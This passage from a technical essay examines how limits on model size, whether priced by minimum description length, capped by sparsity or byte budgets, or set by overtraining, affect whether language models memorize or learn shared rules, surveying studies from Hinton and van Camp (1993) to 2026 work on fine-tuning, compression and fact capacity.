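Ordinary training limits the size of a language model but charges nothing for the weights it uses. Engineers can also put a charge for size into the training objective. If L(M) is the number of bits in the model, L(D | M) the number of bits in the data encoded with its help, and λ the price of one model bit, the two approaches are

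$$\text{price:}\;\; \min_M \; L(D\mid M)+\lambda\,L(M) \qquad\quad \text{cap:}\;\; \min_M \; L(D\mid M)\;\;\text{subject to}\;\; L(M)\le B$$

With λ = 1, the price is the MDL principle. Ordinary language-model training is a cap, because the number of weights fixes B.

In the earlier example, a table needs 10 bits per case and a rule needs 400 bits in all. Ignoring heuristics, the table takes 450 bits for 45 cases, so at a price of 1 the objective favors the rule by 50 bits. Under a cap of 1,000 bits, the objective favors neither until there are 101 cases and the table no longer fits. A price therefore affects models of any size, not only full ones as a cap does. The codes that Qiu and colleagues measured suggest that models trained on 20 tokens per parameter are not full, so a price might change them even where a cap doesn't.

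### Paying for precision with noise

Geoffrey Hinton worked on the price three decades before he argued that a shortage of connections makes language models generalize. In 1993, Hinton and van Camp, in *Keeping Neural Networks Simple by Minimizing the Description Length of the Weights*, proposed to control the information in a weight by adding random noise to it. Each weight becomes a bell curve with a mean μ and a width σ. The sender and the receiver agree in advance on another bell curve, the prior, with mean μ₀ and width σ₀. The number of bits charged for the weight is the divergence between the two curves:

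$$\log_2\frac{\sigma_0}{\sigma}+\frac{\sigma^2-\sigma_0^2+(\mu-\mu_0)^2}{2\sigma_0^2\ln 2}$$

If both means are 0 and the prior has a width of 1, a weight with a width of 0.01 takes 5.9 bits, a weight with a width of 0.5 takes 0.46 bits, and a weight as wide as the prior takes none, since it carries no information. But noise in the weights makes the network's predictions worse. Training adjusts each weight's mean and width together, so a weight stays precise only if its precision saves more bits on the data than it adds to the weight's description.

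A blurred weight takes fewer bits to send, even though the sender still has to pick a precise value. The sender uses a string of random bits to pick it. Once the receiver has decoded the training data, it can rerun the training, work out the bell curve and recover those random bits. Because the message also delivers these bits, the sender can subtract their number from the message's length. Honkela and Valpola (2004), in *Variational Learning and Bits-Back Coding*, credit Wallace with introducing this idea in 1990.

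Hinton and van Camp also showed that ordinary weight decay is a crude version of the same penalty, in which every weight has the same fixed precision and the prior has a fixed width. Weight decay penalizes a weight for its size, regardless of how many of its digits matter.

Hinton and van Camp tested the method on predicting how effective a peptide molecule is from 128 measurements. The network had 521 weights and only 105 training cases. Without any penalty, its squared error on 420 new molecules was 0.967 times the error from always guessing the average. The size penalty reduced this ratio to 0.286, and well-chosen weight decay reduced it to 0.317. The size penalty clearly prevented overfitting, but there is no sign that it helped the network learn a rule. A linear formula with a penalty on its coefficients reached 0.291, although Hinton and van Camp chose that penalty using the test data,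 which makes the result look better than it should.

When they applied the full penalty on the weights' description length from the start, training quickly made all the weights equal and set the output to the average answer, so they started at 5% of the full penalty and raised it in steps. Even then, the useless network that always gave the average answer had the shortest total description they found, which they called "a serious embarrassment" for the MDL principle or for their way of describing weights. Both explanations are plausible. With 105 examples, there may be too little data for any real pattern to save more bits than it takes to store, at least in a code that encodes each weight separately.

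In 2011, *Practical Variational Inference for Neural Networks* extended the approach to most kinds of network, so it has long been possible to minimize a penalty on the weights by gradient descent.

### Counting every bit of a small network

Noise penalizes a network's size only approximately. *A Minimum Description Length Approach to Regularization in Neural Networks* (Abudy, Well and colleagues, 2025) instead counts the bits needed to describe small recurrent networks, which read a string one symbol at a time and carry numbers forward from step to step. It follows a 2022 study by Lan and colleagues, whose networks learned several formal languages perfectly under a minimum description length objective but failed on a harder one because the search was too limited.

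A formal language is a set of strings defined by exact rules. Abudy and colleagues used six:

- aⁿbⁿ contains strings such as aaabbb, with equal numbers of a's and b's, and aⁿbⁿcⁿ adds an equal number of c's.
- Dyck-1 contains correctly matched parentheses. Dyck-2 has two kinds of bracket, so the network must remember which kind to close next.
- The arithmetic language contains nested sums such as ((1+1)+1).
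- Toy-English contains sentences such as "dogs think that dogs chase dogs".

The network has to predict each next symbol with the right probability. In aⁿbⁿ, each a is followed by another a with probability 0.7 and by a b with probability 0.3. After the first b, a network that has counted the a's can predict the rest with certainty. The only uncertainty is in the choice of n, so the lowest average any network can reach is 2.94 bits per string.

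Abudy and colleagues measured a network's size in bits by encoding its number of units, each unit's type and activation function, and the connections between units. They wrote each weight as a fraction, so 0.1 is 1/10 and takes few bits, while 0.02234 is 1117/50,000 and takes many. A correct network for aⁿbⁿ takes 139 bits. Because the bit count changes in jumps, gradient descent can't minimize it. They instead used a genetic algorithm, which makes random changes to copies of networks and keeps the copies that score better.

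They put a correct network into the starting population, so the experiment tests whether an objective keeps a correct answer and provides little evidence about whether a search would find one. They compared the MDL objective with an L1 penalty on the absolute size of the weights and an L2 penalty on their squares, as in weight decay. The last arm had no penalty, but they capped network size at three times that of the correct network to prevent endless growth, so the experiment directly compares penalties with a size cap. The last four columns show the percentage by which each chosen network's loss on new strings exceeded the best possible loss.

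| Language | Correct network (bits) | Network chosen under MDL (bits) | MDL | L1 | L2 | Cap only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| aⁿbⁿ | 139 | 139 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 11.4 | 13.0 |
| aⁿbⁿcⁿ | 241 | 241 | 0.0 | 0.1 | 3.2 | 0.6 |
| Dyck-1 | 113 | 113 | 0.1 | 7.5 | 10.7 | 15.1 |
| Dyck-2 | 579 | 327 | 2.0 | 16.1 | 21.3 | 12.5 |
| Arithmetic | 967 | 431 | −0.4 | 1.0 | 1.4 | 7.0 |
| Toy-English | 870 | 414 | 2.0 | 12.6 | 21.0 | 39.4 |

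(The negative figure arises because the test set covers only strings up to a certain length.)

In every language, the capped networks grew to about three times the size of the correct one, the maximum allowed. They also encoded the 500 training strings in up to 6% fewer bits than the true grammar needs, which is possible only by storing accidents of the sample, such as a length that happened to come up often. So a cap that left room for more than the rule did not preserve the rule, even when training started with it. However, the search scored networks on the same 500 strings repeatedly, which rewarded memorization in a way that one-pass training does not.

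The MDL objective kept the exact network for the three simplest languages but not for Dyck-2. There it selected a 327-bit network that took about 9 bits more than the true grammar to encode the training strings. A separate run that could change only the weights produced an exact 490-bit network. With 500 training strings, the inexact network, which is a heuristic, has a total description about 154 bits shorter than the exact network, which implements the general rule. A rough calculation from the inexact network's extra loss suggests that the exact network would have the shorter total description only after between 3,000 and 10,000 training strings. The network selected for Toy-English was also inexact and gave zero probability to some symbols that do occur.

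With the wiring fixed, the L1 and L2 penalties did much less harm on the three simplest languages, where the loss on new strings stayed within 1.2% of the optimum. On Toy-English, the loss under L2 was still 39% above the optimum.

Abudy and colleagues also started gradient descent from the correct weights for the three simplest languages, with an L1 penalty, an L2 penalty or none. In every case the weights drifted away from the correct solution. On aⁿbⁿ without a penalty, the count rose from 274 bits to 5,524, but the loss on new strings rose only from 0.1% to 0.2% above the optimum. Moving a weight from 0.1 to 0.1003 requires a much longer fraction but barely changes the network's behavior. The noise method would add very few bits for those extra digits, so the large counts reflect the way weights are encoded more than memorization. The penalties had a single untuned strength and usually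 raised the loss on the training strings too, which suggests that they were too strong.

The best MDL networks contain working counters and stacks that handle every string in the language, so an explicit penalty on size can favour a shared mechanism. But the search was helped by having the same activation functions as the correct networks, including, for Dyck-2, rounding down and taking remainders after division by 3. These functions make a stack short to describe. Without them, the same stack might need a longer description than a table of common cases.

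### A cap on connections

Abudy and colleagues warn that a network with few weights isn't necessarily simple, since it could in principle store a whole corpus in the digits of a single weight. Limiting the number of weights can still change how a network computes. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI trained transformers on 10 to 35 billion tokens of Python code, keeping only the largest weights in each matrix after every update and setting the rest to zero. They gradually reduced the share they kept over the first half of training. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in a thousand was nonzero.

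They then wrote 20 small tasks, such as choosing whether to close a string with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, they removed as much of the network as they could while keeping the task loss below a fixed level. What remains is called a circuit. The circuits in the sparse models were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary dense models with a similar loss on code.

The circuit for quotation marks has 12 components joined by 9 connections. One neuron responds to either opening mark, and another distinguishes the two kinds. An attention head then finds the opening mark and copies its kind to the end of the string. The same mechanism works whatever the string contains. When Gao and colleagues disabled the few components in their circuits, the models failed the tasks. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that a substantial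 share of the nonzero weights can also be interpreted individually, which is not the case in dense models.

A small circuit does not necessarily implement an exact algorithm. One model decides whether to close one bracket or two by detecting opening brackets and averaging that signal over all the tokens so far. A later attention head checks whether the average is above a threshold. Two opening brackets among 10 tokens give an average of 0.2, but among 100 tokens only 0.02, so the model fails on long lists. An unmatched bracket in an earlier code comment also causes errors. Gao and colleagues worked out the long-list failure from the circuit, then found that similarly capable dense models fail in the same way. The MDL networks solved bracket matching with counters and stacks. This difference may be due more to the architecture than to the kind of limit, because attention naturally computes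 averages, while a recurrent unit can simply add.

The cap also does not by itself limit the model's bits, because the positions of the nonzero weights hold information as well as their values. The positions of a million nonzero weights can hold up to about 4.7 million bits in a model with 10 million weights, and up to about 11.4 million bits in a model with a billion. Gao and colleagues found that enlarging a model while keeping the number of nonzero weights fixed improved its loss and made its circuits simpler. This shows that having more places to put a connection helps, but it is not evidence of tighter compression.

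Gao and colleagues gave the models a separate dense table of how often each token follows each other token, with about 4.2 million entries, so that the limited weights would not have to memorize those frequencies. Even under the cap, the models did not reduce the frequencies to a rule, and a table was still the best way to store them. Training on more tokens lowered the loss but generally made the circuits larger, so the extra data did not lead the models to simpler mechanisms.

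Gao and colleagues also tested a smooth penalty on the number of nonzero weights. In a small language-modelling task, it gave a slightly higher loss than the cap at every level of sparsity. When the penalty was strong, the model often switched off all its weights and stopped learning, so they had to stop the penalty from pushing the number of nonzero weights below a minimum. Hinton and van Camp's network had collapsed in a similar way. At the start of training, each weight adds its full penalty but does not yet help to predict anything, so removing it is the quickest way to reduce the sum of loss and penalty. A cap that tightens gradually leaves the weights in place until they have become useful.

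Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as dense models of similar ability. Graphics processors are fast because they multiply large, dense blocks of numbers, and scattered nonzero weights don't form such blocks. Gao and colleagues think sparse models of this kind will probably never match the efficiency of dense ones, and they have had trouble keeping the circuits simple in models with more than tens of millions of nonzero weights.

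### Sixteen million bytes

A limit on total bytes leaves engineers free to decide how to use them. From March 18 to April 30, 2026, OpenAI ran a public contest called Parameter Golf, in which each entry had to fit its weights and code into 16,000,000 bytes and train within ten minutes on eight graphics processors. The score was the average number of bits the model needed to encode each byte of unseen web text. According to OpenAI's *What Parameter Golf taught us*, more than 1,000 people submitted over 2,000 entries. The starting model scored 1.2244 bits per byte, and an unofficial history, *Parameter Golf*, lists the final record as 1.0565, which is 14% lower.

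The models had little capacity relative to their training data by either estimate of their size. *Metriplector* (2026) lists the starting model with 9.8 million weights and 7.2 billion training tokens, or about 735 tokens per weight. The file size given in the unofficial history implies about 35 million weights, which would still mean about 200 tokens per weight.

Several of the winning techniques reduced the space needed to store the model. Contestants rounded most weights to 6 or 7 bits after training, and adjusted the remaining weights in each layer to compensate for the rounding errors. They added a correction of about 30 kilobytes to the file to undo some of the remaining error. They also used four special tokens to mark capital letters, so that "the", "The" and "THE" no longer needed separate vocabulary entries. This replaced a table with a rule, but the contestants wrote the rule themselves.

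Only one of the nine techniques that OpenAI highlighted reused layers, running some of the middle ones more than once. The record entry eventually ran layers 3 to 5 three times in a row, which gave 17 steps of processing from 11 layers of weights. Repetition saved bytes but slowed each training step, so the entry ran each layer once for the first 35% of the training time and then began the repeats. The history doesn't include a separate measurement of the repeated layers' contribution, so it is impossible to tell how much of the 14% came from reuse.

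The best entries also improved their scores by learning from the test text. They predicted a passage, recorded the score, and then trained on that passage before predicting the next, as in a prequential code. What the model learned this way did not count towards the 16 million bytes.

None of this shows how a size limit affects a network during training. The contestants considered the limit when they designed the models, and they chose to reuse layers, but the training loss did not include the limit and the rounding happened after training. The limit also did not produce general skills in the models. Given a prompt asking for 15 times 13, the near-record model in the unofficial history repeated the number 1,000.

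A mistake near the end of the contest gives indirect evidence about memorization. A widely copied script put 40,000 of the 50,000 test documents into the training data. The affected entries scored 1.047 and 1.043, little more than 1% better than the best clean entry at the time, which scored 1.0576. The entries may have differed in other ways, but such a small gain is consistent with the claim that a small model keeps little of a document it has trained on briefly.

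### Why large models train without a price

The developers of the large language models described so far did not penalize them for their size in bits during training. One reason is that the exact bit count has no slope for gradient descent to follow. Genetic search does not need a slope, but Abudy and colleagues gave each search 252 processor cores for up to 48 hours to handle networks of a few hundred bits. They suggested that MDL could also help transformers but had not tested it. Adding noise to the weights gives a penalty that does have a slope, but Hinton and van Camp had to phase it in carefully. Some researchers drop the model term from the two-part code. *Learning Options via Compression* (2022) does so on the grounds that the right measure of a network's complexity is hard to compute and that training seems to favour simple solutions anyway.

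Even if the size penalty were easy to compute, it would hardly affect a large model at λ = 1. By the earlier estimate for Llama 3 8B, its 16-bit weights would add only about half a percent to the bits needed to encode its 15 trillion training tokens. Adding a 16-bit weight shortens the total description if it saves more than about one bit per trillion tokens. Under the MDL principle, a larger model would probably be better, but the cost of computation stops developers from building one.

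A larger penalty on size would favor smaller networks more strongly, but it would also sacrifice accuracy that developers want to save bytes they have little reason to save. The penalty was effective in the formal-language experiments because the networks and the data were of similar size, a few hundred bits against about two thousand. In a large language model, replacing a table with a rule a few hundred bits shorter would still improve the training objective in theory, but the gain would be so small next to trillions of bits of data that the ordinary noise of training would probably hide it.

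## Small language models trained on far more data than is compute-optimal

Limited capacity should matter most in small models trained on very large amounts of text. The models that Qiu and colleagues coded were trained on 20 tokens per parameter and seemed to have spare capacity, but Llama 3 8B was trained on about 94 times as many tokens per parameter. If limited capacity makes a model replace separate entries with shared mechanisms, small models trained on this much text should have more of those mechanisms than other models do.

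Engineers call training a model on many more tokens per parameter than is compute-optimal "overtraining". An overtrained model usually keeps getting better at predicting new text, though slowly, whereas an overfitted model gets worse.

### Why developers overtrain

Training a transformer with N parameters on D tokens takes about 6ND arithmetic operations, and processing one token after training takes about 2N. The usual ratio of 20 training tokens per parameter comes from a 2022 calculation by Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind, which doesn't count the computation needed to use the model. If many people will use a model, training a smaller one on more tokens can reduce the total computation, because a smaller model uses fewer operations for each token it processes.

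Meta used about 7.2 × 10²³ operations to train Llama 3 8B. At 20 tokens per parameter, the same number of operations would have trained a model with about 77 billion parameters on 1.5 trillion tokens. That model would probably predict text better, but it would use almost ten times as many operations per token. *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* (Springer, Goyal and colleagues, 2025) cites a study in which longer training was still lowering the loss at up to 10,000 tokens per parameter.

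The cost of use matters even more if a model answers each question many times. Roberts, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal*, looked for the best model size N, number of training tokens D and number of attempts k under two budgets:

$$6ND \le C_{\text{train}}, \qquad 2Nk \le C_{\text{use}}$$

A question counted as solved if any of the k attempts was right. If a model has probability p of success on one attempt, its chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ, so a 1 in 40 chance grows to about 50% over 27 attempts.

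In the main comparison, the budgets allowed a model with 37 million parameters to train on about 115 billion tokens, or 3,100 per parameter, and make 27 attempts at each question. It solved 49.9% of the questions on LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage. The model chosen by the usual rule had 455 million parameters, about 20 training tokens per parameter and two attempts, and it solved 27.3%. Small overtrained models did better on all eight tasks, though on some of them both kinds of model solved almost nothing (0.14% against 0.07% on a set of school science questions). A question also counted as solved if any attempt was right, which is useful only if someone can pick out the right answer. The result explains why a developer might overtrain, but it does not show that a small model has learned anything more general than a larger one.

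Some papers report tokens per parameter as multiples of the recommended ratio. Roberts and colleagues write that Meta trained Llama 2 7B at about 290 times the recommended ratio, and give 857 times for Google's Gemma 7B and 889 for Gemma 2 9B. These figures are tokens per parameter, and the correct multiples are 14, 43 and 44. The table divides token counts from Springer and colleagues, Roberts and colleagues, and *EvoLM* (Qi, Nie and colleagues, 2025) by each model's nominal size, which differs slightly from its exact size.

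| Model | Training tokens | Tokens per parameter | Multiple of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 1.8 to 2 trillion | 257 to 286 | 13 to 14 |
| EvoLM 1B, longest run | 320 billion | 320 | 16 |
| Qwen1.5 4B | 3 trillion | 750 | 38 |
| Gemma 7B | 6 trillion | 857 | 43 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 8 trillion | 889 | 44 |
| Llama 3 8B | 15 trillion | 1,875 | 94 |
| TinyLlama 1B | 2 trillion | 2,000 | 100 |
| OLMo 1B | 3 trillion | 3,000 | 150 |

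At 3.6 bits per parameter, OLMo 1B can store only about 0.001 bits per training token, so if step 1 holds for any language model, it holds for this one.

### Where extra tokens stop helping

Qi and colleagues trained models of 0.5, 1 and 4 billion parameters from scratch on 10 to 320 billion tokens of educational web text, with a complete learning-rate schedule for each run. They measured average accuracy on six multiple-choice tests of common sense and school knowledge. The 1-billion-parameter model's accuracy rose from about 46% at 20 billion tokens to 52% at 80 billion. Doubling the data to 160 billion tokens added less than a percentage point. Across the three sizes, gains became small between 80 and 160 tokens per parameter.

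They also trained the models further on mathematics and example solutions, and with reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers. The table shows the percentage of mathematics problems each model got right by majority vote over 16 attempts.

| Pretraining tokens | 1 billion weights | 4 billion weights |
|---|---|---|
| 80 billion | 21.4 | 20.0 |
| 160 billion | 22.5 | 34.8 |
| 320 billion | 25.0 | not reported |

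Doubling the text from 80 to 160 billion tokens added 1 point for the small model, which already had 80 tokens per weight, and 15 for the large one, which had 20. That is what one would expect if the small model were running out of room. But the usual formula for the loss also gives shrinking returns without any model being full:

$$L(N,D) = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

E is the loss that no model can remove, and A, B, α and β are constants. Each doubling of D removes the same share of the last term, so each doubling helps less than the one before, whatever the model's size. The formula predicts the same gain in loss for both models, so the 14-point difference looks like an effect of size. However, accuracy can jump while loss falls smoothly, because a problem counts as solved only when every step of the answer is right. Qi and colleagues also did not examine how the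 models solved the problems, so a better score could come from a better method or from more stored examples.

### Overtraining and fine-tuning

After pretraining, the long stage on general text, developers usually fine-tune a model before releasing it, training it further on a much smaller and more specialized dataset. Springer and colleagues fine-tuned copies of OLMo 1B, an open model, saved at different points in its pretraining.

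Before fine-tuning, the copies improved steadily up to 3 trillion tokens. After fine-tuning on a set of dialogues with human preferences, the copy from 3 trillion tokens did worse than the copy from 2.3 trillion, by up to 3% on an instruction-following test and about 2% on science questions, and performed roughly as well as the copy from 1.5 trillion. Springer and colleagues call this catastrophic overtraining, though the drop was only 2 or 3%. When they instead taught the model to answer questions about pictures, its picture scores kept rising with more pretraining, but some of its text scores fell. They did not find the effect in a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model trained on up to 3 trillion tokens, which is only about 430 tokens per parameter.

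The OLMo 1B checkpoints all came from one run, in which the learning rate fell as training went on, so they differed in more than the amount of text. To avoid this, Springer and colleagues trained their own models of 15 to 90 million weights on 4 to 128 billion tokens, each with a full learning rate schedule. They then added random noise of a fixed size to the finished weights. The longer the pretraining, the more the noise raised the loss on web text. This damage grew more slowly than the model improved early in training and faster later, so the loss after adding noise first fell and then rose. Fine-tuning at a fixed learning rate produced the same pattern, with an earlier turning point at higher learning rates. A lower rate preserves more of the model's existing abilities, but the model may then learn less of the new task.

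They explain the pattern with a small linear network that has to learn d separate features of different strengths. Training learns the strongest feature first. Suppose the noise has size γ and the nth feature has strength σₙ. Learning that feature changes the loss of the noisy network by at least

$$(2d\gamma^2 - \sigma_n)\,\sigma_n$$

The σₙ² part is what the network gains from learning the feature, and the rest is the extra loss from noise. With 100 features and γ = 0.05, 2dγ² is 0.5. Learning a feature of strength 2 lowers the noisy loss by up to 3, and learning one of strength 1 lowers it by up to 0.5. Learning a feature of strength 0.25 raises the noisy loss by at least 0.06, even though it improves the network when there is no noise. Longer pretraining mostly adds weak features like this one.

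### Whether sensitivity means that the weights are full

Hinton and van Camp counted fewer bits for a weight that tolerates more noise. By that measure, an overtrained model has more information in its weights than it had earlier in training. This fits the estimate that overtrained models have longer codes. A model running out of capacity should also behave this way, because the same disturbance destroys more when each weight carries more of the model's content.

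However, the training method also affects sensitivity. *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) compares ordinary training with a method that favours weights where small changes have little effect. The models had 60 million weights and trained on 12 to 192 billion tokens, or 200 to 3,200 per parameter. Rounding the weights to 4 bits always did less damage after sharpness-aware training, and at the highest token counts it raised the loss only a third to a half as much. Higher peak learning rates and a shorter final decay also reduced the damage. If sensitivity depended only on how much a model had stored, a different training method could reduce it this much only if the model also learned less.

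Other replies support the same conclusion. In *Loss Smoothing for Stable Adaptation Under Distribution Shift*, Patil, Lobacheva and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned OLMo 1B by moving gradually from the pretraining loss to the new one and, separately, by mixing pretraining text into the fine-tuning data. Both methods reduced the damage from overtraining, so the damage depends partly on how developers fine-tune. *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* (2026) reports that stronger weight decay during pretraining gave better fine-tuned models at every learning rate tested, and that the model with the best pretraining score was not always the best after fine-tuning.

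*Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?* (2026) reports that models start to lose their ability to learn new tasks after an amount of training that grows with the number of parameters to the power 0.83. A model seven times as large therefore reaches this onset after only five times as much training. The fitted curve puts the onset for a 7-billion-parameter model at about 9 trillion tokens, which is consistent with Springer and colleagues finding no such loss at 3 trillion. By the same extrapolation, Llama 3 8B would be well past the onset at 15 trillion tokens. But the curve measures training by the number of tasks in a controlled experiment, and the conversion to tokens of web text is rough.

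The evidence on fine-tuning is mixed. In EvoLM, the 1-billion-parameter models' scores on some tasks outside mathematics fell once pretraining passed 160 billion tokens, far earlier than in OLMo 1B. Roberts and colleagues found that fine-tuning somewhat lowered the best number of tokens per parameter but left it well above 20, and their small overtrained models still beat the larger ones after fine-tuning.

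### Giving an overtrained model more room

If a shortage of room is what stops an overtrained model from improving, adding weights should help. Liew and Kato (2025), in *Reusing Overtrained Language Models Saturates Scaling*, tested this in a study of more than 450 runs. In some runs they enlarged a pretrained model, for example by stacking a copy of its layers on top, and continued training on the same kind of text. In others they kept the size fixed and continued on computer code or mathematics. One formula fitted the loss after both stages, with D₁ tokens in the first and D₂ in the second:

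$$L(D_1,D_2) = A\,D_1^{-\alpha_1}\,D_2^{-(\alpha_2-\alpha_3\ln D_1)} + E$$

A larger D₁ lowers the starting loss but also shrinks the exponent on D₂, so the model gains less from each new token. For illustration, if α₂ is 0.2 and α₃ is 0.005, doubling D₂ removes 5.7% of the loss above the floor E after 10 billion tokens of pretraining, but only 4.2% after a trillion.

The slowdown was stronger when Liew and Kato enlarged the model than when they only changed the text. Doubling the layers gives a model more room, so a lack of space does not seem to be the main cause. Still, the new layers are copies of the old ones and may be just as hard to change. Overtrained models also had larger gradients in the second stage, which suggests that their weights are in a steep region where training is difficult. When Liew and Kato grew a model from 0.5 to 1 billion weights, it initially outperformed a new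 1-billion-weight model, but the new model overtook it with enough text.

Their formula also predicts that a base model with less pretraining will eventually end up performing better than one with more. They looked for this crossover in a small enlarged model with up to about 2,000 tokens per parameter, but the differences were too small to distinguish from noise.

### Compressed representations and compressed weights

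The most direct claim that pretraining compresses comes from Conklin, Hosking and colleagues (2026), in *Learning is Forgetting*. They measured a model's representations, the lists of numbers that each layer computes for each token as the model reads a text. Mutual information is the number of bits that one quantity reveals on average about another. If X is the input, Z the representation and Y the text that follows, they track how close this ratio is to 1:

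$$\text{optimality} = \frac{I(Y;Z)}{I(X;Z)}$$

A high value means that most of what the representation retains about the input helps predict what comes next. The measure is based on the information bottleneck, a theory in which a network first takes in information about its targets and then discards details of the input that don't help predict them.

Conklin and colleagues estimate the information in a model's representations by scaling each one to the same length and comparing it with a set of random directions. They record how evenly the representations spread over those directions, and how much less evenly they spread when the current token, or the last two or three tokens, is fixed. The sample is 10,000 passages of web text. They use the estimates to compare models on this sample and don't claim to recover the true amount of information.

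In OLMo 2 models with 7 and 32 billion weights, representations first gained information and then slowly lost it, moving towards the optimum. The change came at about the time the loss began to level off. The representations of the 1-billion-weight model also gained information at first, but then oscillated and drifted slowly away from the optimum. Conklin and colleagues conclude that models with fewer than 7 billion weights struggle to compress late in training. The only model that small in their main comparison has 1 billion weights, so any threshold could lie well below 7 billion.

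The larger models compressed better, which is the opposite of what we would expect if a shortage of room drove compression. Qiu and colleagues found the same with code lengths. Conklin and colleagues suggest that a model needs a certain number of parameters to reach optimal compression. Across 47 open models, those that compressed better in this way also tended to be more capable, with a correlation of 0.52 between the ratio and the average score on six benchmarks.

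A network can have compressed representations without having compressed weights. If it has memorized a random yes-or-no label for each of a million pictures, its weights must hold a million bits, but its last layer needs only one bit per picture, the label. By the information bottleneck measure, that layer is perfectly compressed, even though the network has learned no rule. Conversely, a program that copies its input is very short but must carry every detail of the input through to its output.

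Conklin's essay accompanying the paper, *I am, myself, a lossy compression*, moves between these two senses. Like Hinton, Conklin argues from a lack of space in the weights, but the paper measures which details of a passage survive as the model processes it. It doesn't count the bits in the weights or compare models of different sizes trained the same way on the same text. The paper also cites earlier results on small networks that weaken the general theory. In these networks, whether the compression stage appears can depend on the activation function, and networks can generalize without it.

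### Circuits inside overtrained models

No published study seems to have tracked how the circuits of one model size change as tokens per parameter increase while also measuring recall and general skill. The closest is an appendix to *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026), which examines ten copies of OLMo 2 1B saved during a training run of about 4 trillion tokens. For each of several small tasks, it finds the 10% of the model's components that most affect the answer and measures, roughly, how many of them recur in 95% of the examples.

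This reuse was highest in the first 32 billion tokens, at 44 to 67% depending on the task, and most of its decline came between 76 and 399 billion tokens. For the rest of the main run, reuse was 7 to 19% on addition and 19 to 26% on a task that asks which of two people in a sentence received something. By the argument in Step 4, reuse should instead have risen as the text per weight grew. However, the model's accuracy on addition stayed near chance for most of the run, so a component that recurred in every addition problem was not doing addition. Early in training, a model may use the same components for everything because it makes the same crude guess on every problem. The sentence task is easier to interpret, because disabling its circuit clearly damaged the model's answers from 9 billion tokens to the end of the main run. Disabling it did much less damage after a final stage of training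 on curated text.

*Layerwise Importance Analysis of Feed-Forward Networks in Transformer-based Language Models* (2025) also checks its results under overtraining, in models of 285 million and 1.2 billion weights. Its findings about which layers' feed-forward blocks matter most held. This suggests that overtraining does not completely reorganize a network, but a layer's importance doesn't show whether the layer applies a rule or looks up entries.

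### An experiment to test the prediction

A direct test would keep the model size fixed and increase only the amount of training text. A model with 300 million weights could train on 6, 24, 96, 384 and 1,536 billion tokens, or 20 to 5,120 tokens per weight. The five runs together would take about half a percent of the compute Meta used to train Llama 3 8B. Each run should draw on the same mixture of deduplicated text, see each document once and finish its own learning-rate schedule, because checkpoints from a single run differ in learning rate as well as in the amount of text seen.

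Researchers could plant invented material in the text, as Wei and colleagues did, and use it to measure recall, procedure and sharing in the same models:

| Measure | Planted material and test | If a shortage of room produces shared mechanisms | If it produces only denser storage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | Invented facts at several fixed rates per billion tokens | The rarest facts stay unlearned, however many copies accumulate | The same |
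| Procedure | Invented calculation rules with 20 to 10,000 cases each, and a tenth of the cases kept out of training | With more text, the model solves unseen cases from smaller and smaller families | Unseen cases from small families stay at chance |
| Shared circuits | Each rule in two notations, then disabling the components that matter for one of them | Accuracy falls in both notations, and more so with more text | Most of the damage stays in one notation |

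The recall test cannot distinguish between the two explanations, but it shows whether the model is short of capacity. If recall of rare facts keeps improving with every additional copy, there is no shortage for the other two tests to help explain. The circuit test also needs an unrelated task as a control, because a network short of capacity may use the same components for several tasks without applying a common rule to them.

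More text also gives any model more examples of every rule, whether or not its capacity is limited. The experiment therefore needs a second model, perhaps four times as large, trained on the same five amounts of text. If the small model solves unseen cases from smaller families than the large one does, and shares more components between notations, its limited capacity explains the improvement. If the large model does better on both measures, the additional examples explain the improvement, and limited capacity only holds the small model back. Larger models also learn faster from the same text, so researchers would have to repeat the comparison between small and large models that have reached the same loss.

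## Rare facts and the parameters they need

Many facts have no rule shorter than the list of cases, although Step 4 assumes that whatever recurs in the training text has one. Hunan Normal University dates from 1938, and a model that has never read the date can't work it out from anything else. If the year could be any of about 500, specifying it takes log₂ 500, or about 9 bits. A model that has learned that most universities were founded after 1800 needs about 7.8 bits, and that one rule shortens what it must store for every university. It still has to store the remaining bits separately for each one, however good it is at reasoning.

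### How many facts fit in 8 billion weights

Allen-Zhu and Li measured their figure of 2 bits per parameter on facts of this kind, written in the form (USA, capital, Washington D.C.), and it did not change when they rounded the weights to 8 bits. They estimate that a model with 7 billion parameters could hold 14 billion bits, more than the knowledge in English Wikipedia and textbooks combined.

By the same rule, a model with 8 billion weights could hold 16 billion bits, or about 1.8 billion founding years. But the model also has to tie each year to the right name. Picking out M known names from N possible ones takes log₂(N choose M) bits. If the model knows one in every thousand names it might meet, this adds about 11.4 bits per fact and cuts the total to about 780 million. Capacity also halved when training showed each fact 100 times instead of 1,000, which would reduce the total to about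 390 million. These figures are upper bounds because they assume no weights are used for grammar or anything else.

### Estimating size from obscure questions

In *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, Li (2026) applied this limit in reverse. If facts take up room, the facts a model knows set a lower limit on its size, even when the developer keeps the size secret. Li is the paper's only author and the chief scientist of a start-up called Pine AI.

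The test has 1,400 questions, 200 in each of seven tiers of obscurity. Li sorted them with six "landmark" models of increasing size, placing each question in the tier of the smallest landmark that answered it correctly. Li dropped questions that a smaller landmark got right and a larger one got wrong.

| Tier | Landmark that first answers | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Qwen 2.5, 0.5 billion weights | Capital of Norway |
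| 2 | Qwen 2.5, 7.6 billion | Composer of the *Enigma Variations* |
| 3 | Qwen 3, 32 billion | Founding year of Hunan Normal University |
| 4 | Qwen 3, 235 billion | Research field of the computer scientist Peter Druschel |
| 5 | Kimi K2.5, about 1 trillion | Founding year of Eliot, a town in Maine |
| 6 | Gemini 3.1 Pro, size undisclosed | Research field of the computer scientist Jeffrey Helt |
| 7 | None | Country of the mountain Tadekho Hill |

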